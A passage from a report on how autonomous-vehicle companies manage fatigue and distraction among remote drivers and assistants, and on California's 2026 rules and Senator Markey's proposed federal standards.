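May Mobility gave the most precise answer. Its breaks are similar to those of the remote drivers in Hardin and colleagues' survey, who usually rested for 10 to 15 minutes every hour. If Tesla's three breaks are evenly spaced, they divide the shift into four stretches of just under two hours, which is roughly what the industry suggests for onboard safety drivers.

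Aurora's shifts look the hardest on attention. Its staff work three or four a week, so their total hours are ordinary, but the last hours of a 12-hour night shift coincide with the body clock's low point. One of Waymo's example shifts, from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., has the same problem in a milder form. Aurora's trucks are designed to stop safely if nobody answers, so an assistant who falls asleep should cause only a delay, but a sleepy one who gives a wrong answer is a greater danger.

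Most of these measures depend on people noticing their own fatigue and admitting it. May Mobility asks its staff before each shift whether they are well rested, but someone who needs the day's pay has a reason to say yes even when tired. The company makes it easier to be honest by treating removal for fatigue as non-disciplinary, and Aurora forbids retaliation against people who report fatigue.

Tesla gives its staff a more confusing message. They don't have to continue if they report symptoms of fatigue, but "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and can get them fired. An operator who has been struggling to stay awake for an hour may decide it is safer not to report it.

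Waymo's agents have an advantage over a safety driver on a freeway because they can log out at any moment and the software gives their work to someone else. But the driver who crashed in Mountain View in 2018 was also free to take a break, and fell asleep. In its letter, Waymo doesn't mention fixed breaks for agents or describe anything like the sleepiness surveys, cameras and human raters in its programme for test drivers.

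Several companies have rules to limit distraction. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, and May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing and video. Aurora limits irrelevant conversation in the control room, which should reduce interruptions, although some conversation may help people stay awake on a quiet night.

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its remote staff become tired, or how many mistakes they make late in a shift. Waymo reported an outside audit in 2025, in which the certification company TÜV SÜD visited a remote assistance centre and checked training and daily operations against industry guidance. Waymo's letter includes no results on fatigue.

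### Rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The two groups face quite different requirements in the California DMV text for vehicles under test:

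| | Remote drivers | Remote assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Individual state permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years, with a good record | Valid |
| Training for each type of task | Yes | Yes |
| Fatigue | Company must describe its risk assessments and how it will reduce fatigue | No requirement |
| Staffing | Company must describe how it assigns people to remote driving | Company must describe how it decides how many agents it needs |

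California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.8* applies the same requirements to people who support commercial services, including Waymo's agents, as to people who support test vehicles.

California originally proposed permits for remote assistants too, but its DMV dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants don't drive. The DMV also noted that these workers often change jobs, which would make individual permits a burden. These are sensible reasons not to check assistants' driving records, but weaker reasons to ignore fatigue, since a tired assistant can still give a wrong answer about a school bus.

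Even for remote drivers, California sets no general limit on hours, though companies must describe how they manage fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks are the exception, and must follow the same hours-of-service rules as ordinary truck drivers. The staffing requirement for assistants is more relevant to the power cut, because companies must now explain how they decide how many people should be available. Companies testing driverless cars must also answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, which also depends on having enough staff.

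California's rules require safety drivers on board a test vehicle either to be aware of the system and the surroundings or to monitor actively, and to be able to take over. The rules don't specify how a company should check this. The school bus error and Tesla's three crashes under remote driving all happened in Texas, so California's rules would not have applied to them.

Markey's office reported in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance. NHTSA does require companies to report crashes, and those reports revealed Tesla's three crashes under remote driving to the public. An NHTSA exemption that applies only to Zoox allows it to use remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

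Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff and announced that he was drafting a bill. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the bill would set standards for where remote staff work, how much signal delay is allowed, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report. The list doesn't include working hours, breaks or fatigue.
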